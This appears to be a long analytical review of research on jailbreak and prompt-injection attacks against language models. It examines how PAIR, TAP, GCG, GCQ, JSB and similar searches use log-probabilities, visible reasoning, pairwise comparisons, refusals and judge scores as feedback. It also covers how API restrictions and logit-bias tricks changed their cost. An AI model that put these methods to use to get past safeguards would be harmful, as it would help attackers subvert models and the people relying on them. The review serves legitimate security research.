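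The statistical tests look odd too. Kaneko and Baldwin write that all the adaptive slopes are indistinguishable from −1, with p-values above 0.05, while their table gives 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. That exception is harmless, since among about twenty tests one such value is what chance would produce. The high values are stranger. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, the table gives 0.978 and describes it as the lowest p-value from the three tasks. Even if the true slope were exactly −1, three independent tests would all come out that high only about once in 94,000 tries. Perhaps the caption describes the column wrongly, or the tests overstated the uncertainty in the slopes. (The same caption has every slope as an average over three tasks, although the paper's description of the setup assigns GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 to jailbreaks only.)

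It is still plausible that log-probabilities help a search like GCG, which is built to use them, and the arithmetic of sampling explains why. The tenfold figure is much weaker evidence of what a provider gains by withholding log-probabilities, because an attacker without them can switch methods.

### Visible reasoning

Kaneko told MBZUAI that the project began around the time DeepSeek started showing its models' reasoning, when he wondered whether this made attacks easier. A refusal may be one polite sentence, but the reasoning behind it might include the rule that applied, the phrase that caused concern, and the innocent reading that the model rejected. An attacker could use each of these to plan the next attempt.

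The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, however. GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models don't normally write out reasoning before they answer, so Kaneko and Baldwin prompted them to do so. This showed the attacker more, but it also changed how the target behaved, and reasoning step by step may have led it to different answers. Some of the saving could come from targets being easier to break when they reasoned aloud. A cleaner test would have the model reason every time and show the reasoning to only half of the attackers. This would also match the choice that providers of reasoning models face, which is whether to show reasoning that the model does anyway.

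The grading could have added to the effect. If the moderation classifier that judged the jailbreaks received the reasoning along with the answer, it might have scored a model as jailbroken for discussing the harmful request at length, even if the model then refused.

The result also applies only to full reasoning traces. OpenAI and Anthropic offer summaries at most, and a summary may or may not include the part useful to an attacker, which is that the request looked like an attempt to get malware. Neither of the two main studies tested summaries.

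Users may be able to recover reasoning that a provider hides. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) recovered reasoning traces from leading models whose providers conceal them, and describes several earlier papers with the same aim. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) studies users who see only a model's ordinary text output and try to obtain its reasoning through prompts alone. Those users want the traces to train their own model, and reasoning that resembles the original may be good enough for that. Someone searching for a jailbreak needs to learn how the target reasoned about one particular request, and a plausible reconstruction could mislead them. It is therefore still unclear whether recovered reasoning would speed up a jailbreak search. It is also unclear how much genuine reasoning would.

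### Asking the target to compare

Zhang and colleagues found a different substitute for log-probabilities that requires only the target's text output. Their attacker prompts the target to pick which of two candidate inputs is closer to the goal, keeps that input, makes a random change to it and repeats the comparison.

Researchers first asked an open vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that a picture contained a dog. This failed because the model nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, so a small improvement in the attack almost never changed the score. Asking it to compare two candidates worked better. The model's weights are public, so the researchers could check each answer against the model's probabilities. It sometimes chose the worse candidate, but only when the two were nearly equal. More often, it missed a real improvement.

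Missing an improvement slows the attacker's search but doesn't undo any progress. If one random change in ten is an improvement and the model detects half of these improvements, the attacker finds a usable change about every 20 attempts, instead of every ten with exact log-probabilities.

The researchers then compared this attack with one that used log-probabilities. They tested jailbreaks, prompt injections and altered images. A *prompt injection* hides an instruction in material that a model processes for someone else, such as a document it has to summarise. It counted as a success if the model carried out the instruction, for instance by sending an email. An image attack changed a photograph slightly so that the model no longer recognised its contents. The table gives attack success rates for every target on which Zhang and colleagues ran both versions from the same kind of start.

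| Attack and target | Before the search | With log-probabilities | With text comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Injection, GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Injection, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak, Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
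| Jailbreak, GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0% | 93.0% | 5.3% |
| Image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 96.5% | 21.0% |
| Image, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0% | 82.5% | 47.4% |
| Image, Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 45.6% | 26.3% |
| Image, Llama-3.2-90B | 0% | 10.5% | 28.1% |
| Image, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 87.7% | 50.8% |

On prompt injection, the two signals were about equally good. There were only 56 test cases, so the gaps on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini amount to one case each, in opposite directions. The larger gap on Llama could also be chance. (Its first two percentages fit a total of 57 cases, not 56, so the row may combine two slightly different sets.)

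Three of the four jailbreak results are little help in comparing the signals, because both attacks succeeded on all 50 requests. These success rates would reveal a difference in speed only if the slower attack reached the 200-query limit before succeeding. The paper gives average query counts only for the text version, and they are low, ranging from 4.9 for GPT-4.1 mini to 32.4 for Llama-3.1-8B among these four targets.

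The attack using text comparisons broke GPT-4.1 mini on 49 requests, and the one using log-probabilities broke it on 28, a difference much too large to be chance. But access to log-probabilities can't itself hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore them. The two attacks also had different objectives. The log-probability attack pushed the target towards an affirmative opening, while the text attack asked which candidate prompt was less likely to be refused. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing for an affirmative opening triggered the model's defences, whereas a request to compare two prompts looked harmless. Separating the effect of the signal from that of the objective would require an attack that uses log-probabilities to reduce the chance of a refusal, which the paper doesn't test.

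The jailbreak searches began with text that earlier researchers had designed for particular models, and that text alone jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo on 27 of the 50 requests. When Zhang and colleagues started with random text, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78% and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9. On Llama-3.1-70B, the starting text made almost no difference.

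### Where log-probabilities still won

The image attacks are the paper's closest thing to a controlled comparison. As far as the paper describes them, both versions altered a random square of the picture and kept the alteration if it helped, and they differed only in whether they judged this from log-probabilities or from text. The log-probability version succeeded more often on five of the six models, usually by a wide margin. Both versions mostly failed on the exception, Llama-3.2-90B, with 6 successes out of 57 images using log-probabilities and 16 using text.

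Comparisons failed with the smallest Qwen model because it always chose the first picture, even after the researchers swapped the two, so its answers carried no information about the pictures. The 72-billion-parameter version told the pictures apart well enough to bring the success rate to 47%, but log-probabilities did much better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they are better at comparing images. The Qwen results fit that claim. The Llama results provide little evidence either way, because the two models' rates, 26.3% and 28.1%, differ by only one image. Among Anthropic's models, however, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 was the most vulnerable, at 45.6%, compared with 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 26.3% for Claude Opus 4. A more capable model may be better at judging which image is closer to fooling it, but also harder to fool.

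In a harder version of the task, the attacker had to make the model mistake the object in a picture for a specific other object, such as a dog for a fish. On the Qwen and Llama models, attacks using log-probabilities succeeded, but those using text comparisons never did. Comparisons helped somewhat on stronger models. The best result was on GPT-5 mini, where the success rate rose from 70.1% to 79.0%, a difference of five images.

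A good starting point made the choice of signal matter less. The researchers altered images using open models they controlled, then started the search from those images. The prepared images alone fooled GPT-4o mini 92.9% of the time. Text comparisons raised this to 94.7% and log-probabilities to 98.2%, so the gap between the two signals shrank from 37 points to 3.5, or two images. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it shrank from 75.5 points to 24.6. An attacker who starts close to success has less searching to do, and withholding log-probabilities doesn't stop anyone from preparing images on a different model.

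### When almost every attempt fails

Both studies leave open how much a graded signal adds to a plain record of successes and failures. The graded signal should matter most early in a difficult search, when every attempt fails and only it can rank the failures.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) tested how much finer-grained feedback helps prompt injection. Its method trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with basic rewards that depend on whether the injection worked and whether the target still did its legitimate job. A separate feedback model compares attempts and supplies a finer-grained reward. Removing the feedback model lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points on an easier target and by 11.57 points on GPT-5-nano, where attacks rarely succeeded.

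GPT-4.1-nano was much easier to jailbreak than GPT-5-nano. With neither the training nor the feedback model, generating several attempts and keeping the best gave a success rate of 90.51% on GPT-4.1-nano and 17.36% on GPT-5-nano. Even a perfect signal could therefore add less than ten percentage points on GPT-4.1-nano. Many targets in jailbreak studies are that weak, so results from them will tend to understate how much a graded signal helps against a well-defended model.

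The graded signal in *Learning to Inject* came from the attacker's side, so the target's provider could not switch it off. An experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, gives some idea of how such a signal compares with one from inside a model. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained an attacker to choose among several ways of continuing a conversation. Its main reward came from *attention*, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the next token. APIs don't return these weights. With this reward, the attack succeeded 96% of the time. The rate fell to 88% when GPT-4's 0-to-10 score for the harmfulness of the reply replaced that reward and the rest of the training stayed the same. Choosing at random succeeded 64% of the time.

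A judge that read only text therefore provided 24 of the 32 points by which the internal signal beat random choice. The experiment covered one small model. It also used the signals as rewards to train the attacker, so it doesn't show how many queries either signal would save during a single attack. Still, the result suggests that hiding a model's internals removes only part of the advantage of a graded signal.

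### How text can replace a hidden number

The attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's study and those in Zhang and colleagues' study see only text, but they query the target differently. Kaneko and Baldwin's attackers send attempts and try to infer from the replies how close each came to succeeding. Most of these replies are refusals that resemble one another, so each reveals little. Zhang and colleagues' attackers ask the target directly which of two attempts came closer. If the two answers are about equally likely and the target answers accurately, each reply provides nearly one bit of information.

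The channel was the same in both cases, and only the question changed, as in the game of twenty questions. The target's probabilities shape everything it writes, so an API that conceals them still returns text that depends on them. Sampling recovers them slowly. Comparison recovers only their order, but does so in one query, and the order is all that a search needs if it keeps the better of two candidates. (Some API settings offer a third route, by letting the caller work out the log-probabilities themselves.)

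The choice of method could matter more than the choice of signal. Zhang's text-only jailbreaks took between 4.9 and 79.3 queries on average, depending on the target, which is fewer than the hundred or so that Kaneko and Baldwin report for attackers with log-probabilities. Text-only attacks therefore don't always need a thousand queries. The studies used different targets, starting texts and tests for success, so the figures don't show that comparing is better than reading log-probabilities.

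This substitute works only if the target agrees to make the comparisons, and some targets refused. GPT-4o mini compared prompt injections, where the success rate was the 87.5% shown in the table, but consistently refused to compare jailbreaks, so the method gave the attacker no signal for them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused on 60% of the jailbreak requests. Zhang and colleagues propose training models to decline such comparisons in general, but warn that this could also block people with legitimate reasons to ask a model how confident it is. A model that declines still returns a reply, which an attacker can give to a judge.

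## Experiments on refusals, partial answers and judge scores

A target model that refuses a request still returns text, and many automated attacks use only that text to guide their search. Suppose someone asks a model to help them read another person's email. The reply "I can't help with that" shows only that the attempt failed. If the model adds that the account belongs to someone else, the attacker learns what it objected to. If it explains in general terms how such break-ins happen but leaves out the steps, the attacker learns that the wording partly worked.

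A judge turns these differences into scores or written critiques that software can use. An attack can use scores to rank its attempts and decide when to stop, and critiques to decide what to change next.

### PAIR and TAP

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, automated this process with PAIR, the rewriting attack that Kaneko and Baldwin later used. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacking model receives the reply and the verdict and writes another prompt. The attacking model keeps the whole exchange in its context, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

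In the paper's 2024 revision, the judge outputs only yes or no. The search ends at the first yes, so the attacking model receives only no verdicts, which give it no information. Its only guidance is the wording of the target model's replies, which Chao's team cut off at 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words.

PAIR held up to 30 separate conversations about each request, with at most three prompts in each. It jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of requests, Gemini Pro on 73%, Llama 2 on 4% and Claude 2.1 on none. Successful attacks took between 10 and 56 queries on average, depending on the target, while GCG used about 256,000 per request. Feedback isn't the only reason PAIR needed so few queries. Each conversation could use the target's replies at most twice, and trying 30 different openings is a reasonable way to search even without reading the refusals.

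TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), also from 2023, relies more on the judge's score. The attacking model writes several variants of a prompt, and the search drops the off-topic ones. It then scores the target's replies, keeps the prompts with the highest scores and branches again from those. A wrong score can make the search discard a useful prompt or keep a weak one.

Both methods still work to some extent on much newer models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried 7,826 harmful requests on three of Anthropic's models. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of them with Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% with Claude Fable 5.1. Rewording each request once in a persuasive way, with no feedback, succeeded on 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6% respectively. Fixed disguises such as ciphers succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on the two models where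 Franco tested them.

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining weakness. But TAP also gets several attempts at each request where the single rewording gets one, and many of its successes came early. It ran for at most three steps, and the first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. If the first step is the opening round, as TAP's design implies, the attacker hadn't yet seen a reply, so more than half of these successes owed nothing to feedback. (The totals don't match the 393 and 685 confirmed jailbreaks given elsewhere in the paper, so the shares are approximate.)

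### What refusals teach an attacker

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that refusals help the attackers they are meant to stop. An appendix describes PAIR attacks on a target behind an input filter. The first two columns below are from the paper, and the others follow from them.

| Step | Attacks that had succeeded | New successes | Success rate among attacks still running |
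|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12 | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 14 | 16% |
| 3 | 36% | 10 | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 44 | 69% |
| 5 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the filter's accurate early refusals guided the attacker to prompts that eventually got past it. However, according to its caption, the table covers only successful attacks, so the total had to reach 100% whether or not the refusals helped. In the paper's main results, PAIR never succeeded on more than 90% of requests, even against models with no filter. The filter stopped 88% of first prompts, but these also come from attacks that eventually succeeded, so the figure doesn't measure how often the filter stops attacks in general.

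The timing of the successes provides some evidence that the attempts got better. If every attempt had the same chance of success, at least 60 of the 100 successes would have come in the first three steps, because each step would leave fewer attacks for the next. Only 36 did, though the success rate barely changed until the fourth step.

Refusals may have caused the improvement, but the attacking model could also see its own earlier prompts. It may have run out of obvious approaches and moved on to better ones, as it might have done without reading a single reply. To tell these explanations apart, Zhao's team would have needed a second group of attacks in which the attacking model kept its history but saw the same placeholder in place of every refusal. They didn't run one. (Their defence, which answers with fake successes, is a different test, because it also persuades the attacker to stop.)

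Franco's results include something a little like that missing group. Fable 5 returned no text in 44% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. TAP succeeded less often against Fable 5 overall, but among attempts that drew a reply, its success rates against the two models were almost the same, 9.7% and 10.1%. Blank replies clearly prevented some jailbreaks because the attacker got no answer. They may also have slowed the search by giving the attacker no guidance, but this is harder to say because the figures don't show how many blank replies an attack received before it succeeded.

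### Giving the attacker a better critique

If the wording of replies guides the search, an attacker who reads them more carefully should do better. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack based on this idea, called JSB. JSB grades every reply with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing out a verdict. Jev estimates how likely it is that the reply engages with the harmful request rather than refusing, changing the subject or repeating the question. It also rates how relevant, specific and complete the reply is. The overall score is the probability of engagement multiplied by the specificity rating, so a compliant reply with no content scores close to zero.

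The attacking model receives only part of this: the overall score as a whole number from 1 to 10, one sentence about the main weakness, and an instruction from a fixed list of strategies. JSB uses the rest to decide whether to keep refining an approach, switch to another or restart from the best attempt so far.

Tan and colleagues allowed each attack ten queries for each of 100 AdvBench requests. The table shows how often each attack succeeded according to the HarmBench classifier, a widely used grader that was not part of the searches.

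| Target | PAIR | TAP | JSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models (average) | 58.8% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% | 19% |

JSB's lead over TAP on the open models is too large to be chance. On Claude Haiku 5.5 the lead is four requests, which could easily be chance. The gap after 40 queries, when JSB had succeeded on 31% and TAP on 25%, could also easily be chance.

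The paper credits the detailed feedback, but its experiments can't separate the feedback's effect from those of the other changes. Tan's team varied the query budget, the score at which JSB stops and the model that writes the prompts. They didn't test JSB's search with a plain score, or TAP with Jev's diagnosis. The attacks also used different judges, with GPT-4o mini scoring replies for PAIR and TAP. The choice of judge matters at the end as well as during the search, because an attack that ran out of queries submitted the attempt its own judge had rated highest. A more accurate judge could have picked a better attempt from the same ten replies.

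The comparison with PAIR has another problem. Tan's team ran PAIR with 30 parallel conversations. If PAIR opened all 30 before refining any, none of its first ten queries could build on earlier replies. JSB ran six conversations, so four of its first ten queries could.

Tan and colleagues also tested a weaker model for writing the prompts, replacing Mixtral with Vicuna-13B. Against Qwen2.5-7B, TAP's success rate fell from 76% to 32%, while JSB's fell only from 86% to 78%. A weak model evidently benefits from being told what to do next, but the help could come from the diagnosis or just from the ready-made strategies.

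Providers can run judges too. Tan's team tested a filter that blocked any reply Jev gave at least half the maximum score. On the same target, the filter reduced JSB's success rate from 86% to 1% and TAP's from 76% to 4%. The team applied it only after the search had finished, so no attack could adapt to it. JSB's replies were also easy to filter because JSB had used its queries to search for replies that Jev would score highly.

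### Changing the feedback and keeping the search

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the feedback. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, which compared attention with a judge's score on Qwen3-8B, also tested a reward that recorded only whether an attempt had succeeded. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with this yes-or-no reward, compared with 88% with the judge's score and 64% with random moves. It needed 3.10 rounds with the yes-or-no reward and 2.45 with the judge's score.

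The judge's score beat random choice by 24 percentage points, and a yes-or-no reward for success thus achieved 18 of those points. The paper's percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 requests, so the remaining six points would amount to nine requests, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the target was easy to break, which gave the attacker many successes to learn from. A yes-or-no reward would probably help less against a better-defended target.

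*MEEA* (2025) describes an attack that spreads a request over several turns and normally combines a jailbreak judge's score with measures of toxicity and similarity in meaning. When the attack used only the judge's score, its success rate fell from 94.7% to 76.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 95.6% to 77.0% on GPT-4. The extra measures mattered about as much as the search method, since success fell to 75.1% and 71.6% when the researchers removed the step that repeatedly altered the prompts.

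X-Teaming, another multi-turn attack, normally rewrites a prompt until the reply scores higher than every earlier one or the attack runs out of tries. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) let it move on after a few turns without improvement, and its success rate against GPT-4o fell. They take this as evidence that the attack depends on steadily rising scores. That is plausible, but the altered attack also did less rewriting, and having fewer attempts may explain some of the drop.

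### How much judges disagree

Scores guide a search well only if they measure what the attacker wants, and judges often disagree about whether a reply provides it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, had four judges grade the same stored replies. For requests disguised as unfinished computer code, the attack's success rate varied by a factor of two to four depending on the judge, mostly because the judges disagreed about whether half-completed code counted as a success.

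The gap between judges can be far wider. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) graded 12 million replies from a small Qwen model. The safety classifier Granite Guardian labelled 4.4% of them harmful, while the HarmBench classifier labelled 0.3% harmful. Franco had five large models judge 6,840 replies that the attacks' own scorers had flagged as successes. Four of the models each labelled between 58% and 67% of the replies harmful, and the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled only 20% harmful.

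Some of this comes from different standards, since people also disagree about how much of an answer makes a jailbreak. But judges also make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, on 88% of replies. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless replies, and Chao's team chose it because they cared most about not overstating success. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the combination of judges with the best balance of those tested missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

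Many judging mistakes come from the tone of a reply. Some judges overrate empty replies that sound cooperative. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that others react to a sentence of refusal and overlook what follows it. Franco read a sample of replies that all five models had called harmful and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. Most of these then supplied the requested content. One began by declining to help with emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

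Gong and colleagues show that scores are sensitive to wording. They trained a model to reword replies so that they sounded more harmful, and checked that the meaning stayed the same. Depending on the judge, the score rose for 62% to 70% of replies on a 10-point scale and for 45% to 54% on a 4-point scale. A finer scale lets a search detect smaller gains, but some of those gains may reflect only a change in style.

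The largest comparison of judges with human labels also had the worst results. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that a judge had flagged as jailbreaks. The human labellers considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On balanced samples of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. Averaging their scores didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The sample exaggerates the problem in one way, because it leaves out ordinary refusals, which any judge can recognise. But near the end of a search, an attacker needs to tell real successes from convincing failures, and these judges were bad at that.

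### What a noisy judge does to a search

*ATTCK-R* (2026) points out that judging errors enter twice, first when the judge's feedback steers the attack and again when a judge counts the successes. Its own judge seemed fairly accurate on 279 replies that people had labelled. It wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless replies and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones, so 87% of the replies it flagged were harmful.

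On a well-defended target, the same error rates would make most of the judge's flags wrong. Suppose 1% of attempts produce a harmful reply. The judge would flag about 10% of all replies, and only one flag in twelve would be right. A search that stopped at the first flag would end after about ten queries on average, usually without a jailbreak. With a perfect judge, it would end after about 100 queries with a real one. In practice, *Escaping Alignment* found that almost all of Granite Guardian's flags were false on the 20 prompts that were hardest to break.

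Franco's figures suggest that false alarms ended many searches early. In the PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8, only 15.5% of the replies that PAIR's scorer flagged as successes were confirmed by at least four of the five models that checked them. Those 333 confirmed replies imply about 2,150 flags in 4,346 attempts. PAIR stops when its scorer reports a success, so roughly two in five searches may have ended on a reply that failed this strict test. An attacker who reads the flagged reply can restart the search, so false alarms add some reading but few extra queries.

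Llama Guard missed 47% of successful jailbreaks in Chao's test. An attacker who trusts a judge with that miss rate needs nearly twice as many queries before recognising a success.

An attacker can also reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before stopping. When Tan and colleagues raised JSB's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1, its success rate on the open models rose from 83.2% to 90.6%, and the average number of queries rose from 6.7 to 13.0. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 queries without further improving the success rate.

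Random judge errors in the middle of a search matter less than they might seem to. Suppose one reply deserves a score one point higher than another, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point. The judge will rank the two correctly 76% of the time. If the attacker averages four of the judge's scores for each reply, that rises to 92% without any more queries to the target model, provided the errors are independent.

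Averaging doesn't remove a bias, such as higher scores for a cooperative tone, and the search will drift towards whatever the judge overrates. Schwinn and colleagues found signs of this in several attacks, where human labels showed that replies from later stages of the search were no more harmful than those from earlier stages. But they labelled only replies that a judge had already flagged. If the search was turning more refusals into harmful answers without making the answers more harmful, their data wouldn't show it.

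More attempts also give a judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand will produce about ten false successes in 10,000 attempts. In Schwinn's study, the Best-of-N attack made as many as 10,000 attempts per request. It sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply most likely to be harmful. On one target, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed.

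Errors like these also affect comparisons between signals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains that a judge may overrate one attack or target and underrate another, so using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In Tan's results, TAP scored nearly 14 points higher than PAIR on the open models with the HarmBench classifier, but the average scores for their replies from a second grader, StrongREJECT, were almost the same, at 0.725 and 0.716 out of 1. JSB came first with both graders.

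### Refusal wording, stop reasons and timing

None of these experiments varied the wording of refusals while keeping the rest of the attack the same, so they don't show how much more an explanation helps an attacker than a flat refusal. A researcher could measure this by running one attack on one target, showing the model's own refusals in half the searches and a fixed sentence in the other half, and comparing the number of queries needed.

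Zhang, Guan and colleagues report that Anthropic's filter returned empty replies to between 82% and 93% of the requests disguised as code that they sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted every empty reply as a refusal, which is reasonable for measuring success. An attacker might distinguish between the two, because an empty reply suggests that a filter blocked the request, while a written refusal suggests that the model itself refused. A refusal that named a policy category such as "cyber" would reveal more, particularly if the request touched on several forbidden subjects. These studies didn't test whether attackers gain anything from these signals.

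They didn't test cutting off a streamed answer either. An answer that stops after three paragraphs has probably come closer to what the attacker wants than one that stops after three words, and the last few words may show what triggered the filter. PAIR's results suggest that a fragment can be enough to guide the search, since the attacking model received at most the first 150 tokens. But Chao's team didn't compare different lengths, and their targets stopped at a fixed point regardless of content.

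If a filter that blocks prompts before the model starts writing responds faster than the model would, response time could reveal where a block happened. None of the attacks used timing, and network delays would make it a noisy signal. To hide this difference, a provider would have to delay its fastest refusals.

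## What happened when providers restricted log-probabilities

Providers can't control a judge that an attacker runs, but they can restrict the log-probabilities their own models return, and the largest providers have been doing so. OpenAI narrowed access in 2023 and again in 2024, and Google withdrew log-probabilities from its newer models in 2026. These changes give only a rough measure of how the restrictions affected attackers who had relied on log-probabilities, because the published attacks don't test the same model before and after a change. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the resources an attack needed and which attacks kept working.

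### September 2023: OpenAI stops scoring supplied text

OpenAI's API once reported log-probabilities for text the caller supplied as well as text the model wrote. A caller could send an input followed by any sentence and learn from one call how likely the model was to continue the input with that sentence. This likelihood was an ideal score for an attacker who wanted the model to produce a particular sentence, because it rose or fell with every change to the input.

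In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) date the removal of this feature to around September 2023. They attacked a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that lacked it, trying to make the model reproduce specific harmful sentences word for word, which is harder than a jailbreak. AutoDAN, an attack designed for jailbreaks, succeeded at this for one of 574 sentences on a small open model.

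Hayase's team built its own attack, GCQ (greedy coordinate query), a version of GCG that works without the target's gradients. The attacker uses a small open model on their own computer to find promising changes to the input, then uses the target's log-probabilities to choose which changes to keep. In a test on two open models, none of the inputs tuned only on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna produced its intended sentence on the 7-billion-parameter version. When the team also used the smaller model's log-probabilities to choose among the changes, 38.8% of the inputs did.

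On GPT-3.5 Turbo, researchers had to rebuild the missing score one token at a time. The API still listed the most likely next tokens with their log-probabilities and accepted a logit bias. A token with a probability of one in a million would never appear on that list. But a bias that multiplies its odds by a million raises its probability to about 50%, and a caller who knows the multiplier can divide it out to recover the original probability.

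Scoring a 20-token sentence with a 20-token input this way takes 610 tokens over 20 calls, according to the formula from Hayase and colleagues. Before the change, one call of about 40 tokens was enough, so the restriction made each score roughly 15 times as expensive.

The attack was still cheap. It succeeded on 79.6% of the sentences for at most 10 cents each and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents, and the whole run cost $80. Most failures were on long sentences. The team retried 39 of these with a longer input and a limit of $2 each, and all 39 succeeded, at an average cost of 41 cents. If the old feature had still existed, a 10-cent search might have cost less than a cent, but an attacker would hardly notice the saving.

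These results were only partly due to feedback. The team started each search from a text designed to get the model to produce the target sentence, and for 28% of the sentences, that text worked without any search. When the search started from random text, it succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 sentences.

### March 2024: the logit bias loses its effect on the reported numbers

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) combined logit bias with log-probabilities to recover the last layer of several OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission.

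A model's last layer turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are far fewer internal numbers than scores, perhaps a few thousand against 100,000. Suppose a tiny model computes scores for five words from two internal numbers. If two of its score lists aren't multiples of each other, every other list it can produce is a weighted sum of those two. An observer who collects lists and finds that two are enough to produce all the others learns that the model uses two internal numbers.

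The same method works at full size. On Pythia, an open model with 2,048 internal numbers, new score lists added no new information after about the first 2,048. A further calculation recovers the layer's weights, except for a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the outputs.

Extracting the layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 to find only the number of internal values. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the number of values and asked them not to publish it.

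They reported the attack to the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI's change is probably the one that Hayase and colleagues date to March 2024. After that change, callers could still set a logit bias and see the top log-probabilities, but the bias no longer affected which tokens appeared in the list.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack would cost ten times as much if callers could use only one of the two features at a time. Stealing the layers of ada and babbage would then have cost $160 in total instead of $16, and stealing the GPT-3.5 layer perhaps $20,000. The team saw no immediate practical use for a stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one. Few people would pay $20,000 for one layer, so the restriction may have been enough in this case.

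For GCQ the effect is less clear. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) says that OpenAI's change made attacks of this kind "ineffective". Hayase and colleagues agree that their technique stopped working on OpenAI's models, but say that in May 2024 the log-probabilities could still be inferred another way, at a much higher price. They didn't rerun the attack at that price, so it is unknown how far the attack's price would have risen from 10 cents a sentence.

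### An attack that needed only one word

The March change did not stop Andriushchenko and colleagues, because their attack needed the log-probability of only one word, an agreeable opening that tends to lead a model to comply. They placed the harmful request in a handwritten template and added a string of tokens. They then changed a few of the tokens at random and kept each change that made the agreeable word more likely.

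OpenAI's API listed the 20 most likely tokens, and with a suitable template the agreeable word was usually among them, so the attack didn't need a logit bias. OpenAI began providing these lists in December 2023, about three months after it stopped scoring supplied text. The models that Andriushchenko's team attacked included the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, released two months after OpenAI changed how the logit bias worked. They jailbroke it on all 50 of their test requests, counting only replies to which GPT-4, as judge, gave the highest score.

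Restricting log-probabilities hinders an attack only if the attack needs the values that were restricted. Reproducing an exact sentence requires the values of many unlikely tokens, and stealing a layer of the model requires thousands of values for each input, so both attacks became more expensive. A jailbreak may need only the log-probability of one likely word, which the API still supplied.

Log-probabilities helped much more against some targets than others. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on every request. On GPT-4 Turbo, it succeeded on 28%, and searching raised this to 96%. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely, and searching from it helped very little. A template written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests alone and on 100% with a search. On Llama 2 7B, an open model, the template alone always failed. Adding a search succeeded on about half of the requests,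 and on all of them when the search began with a string that had already worked on an easier request.

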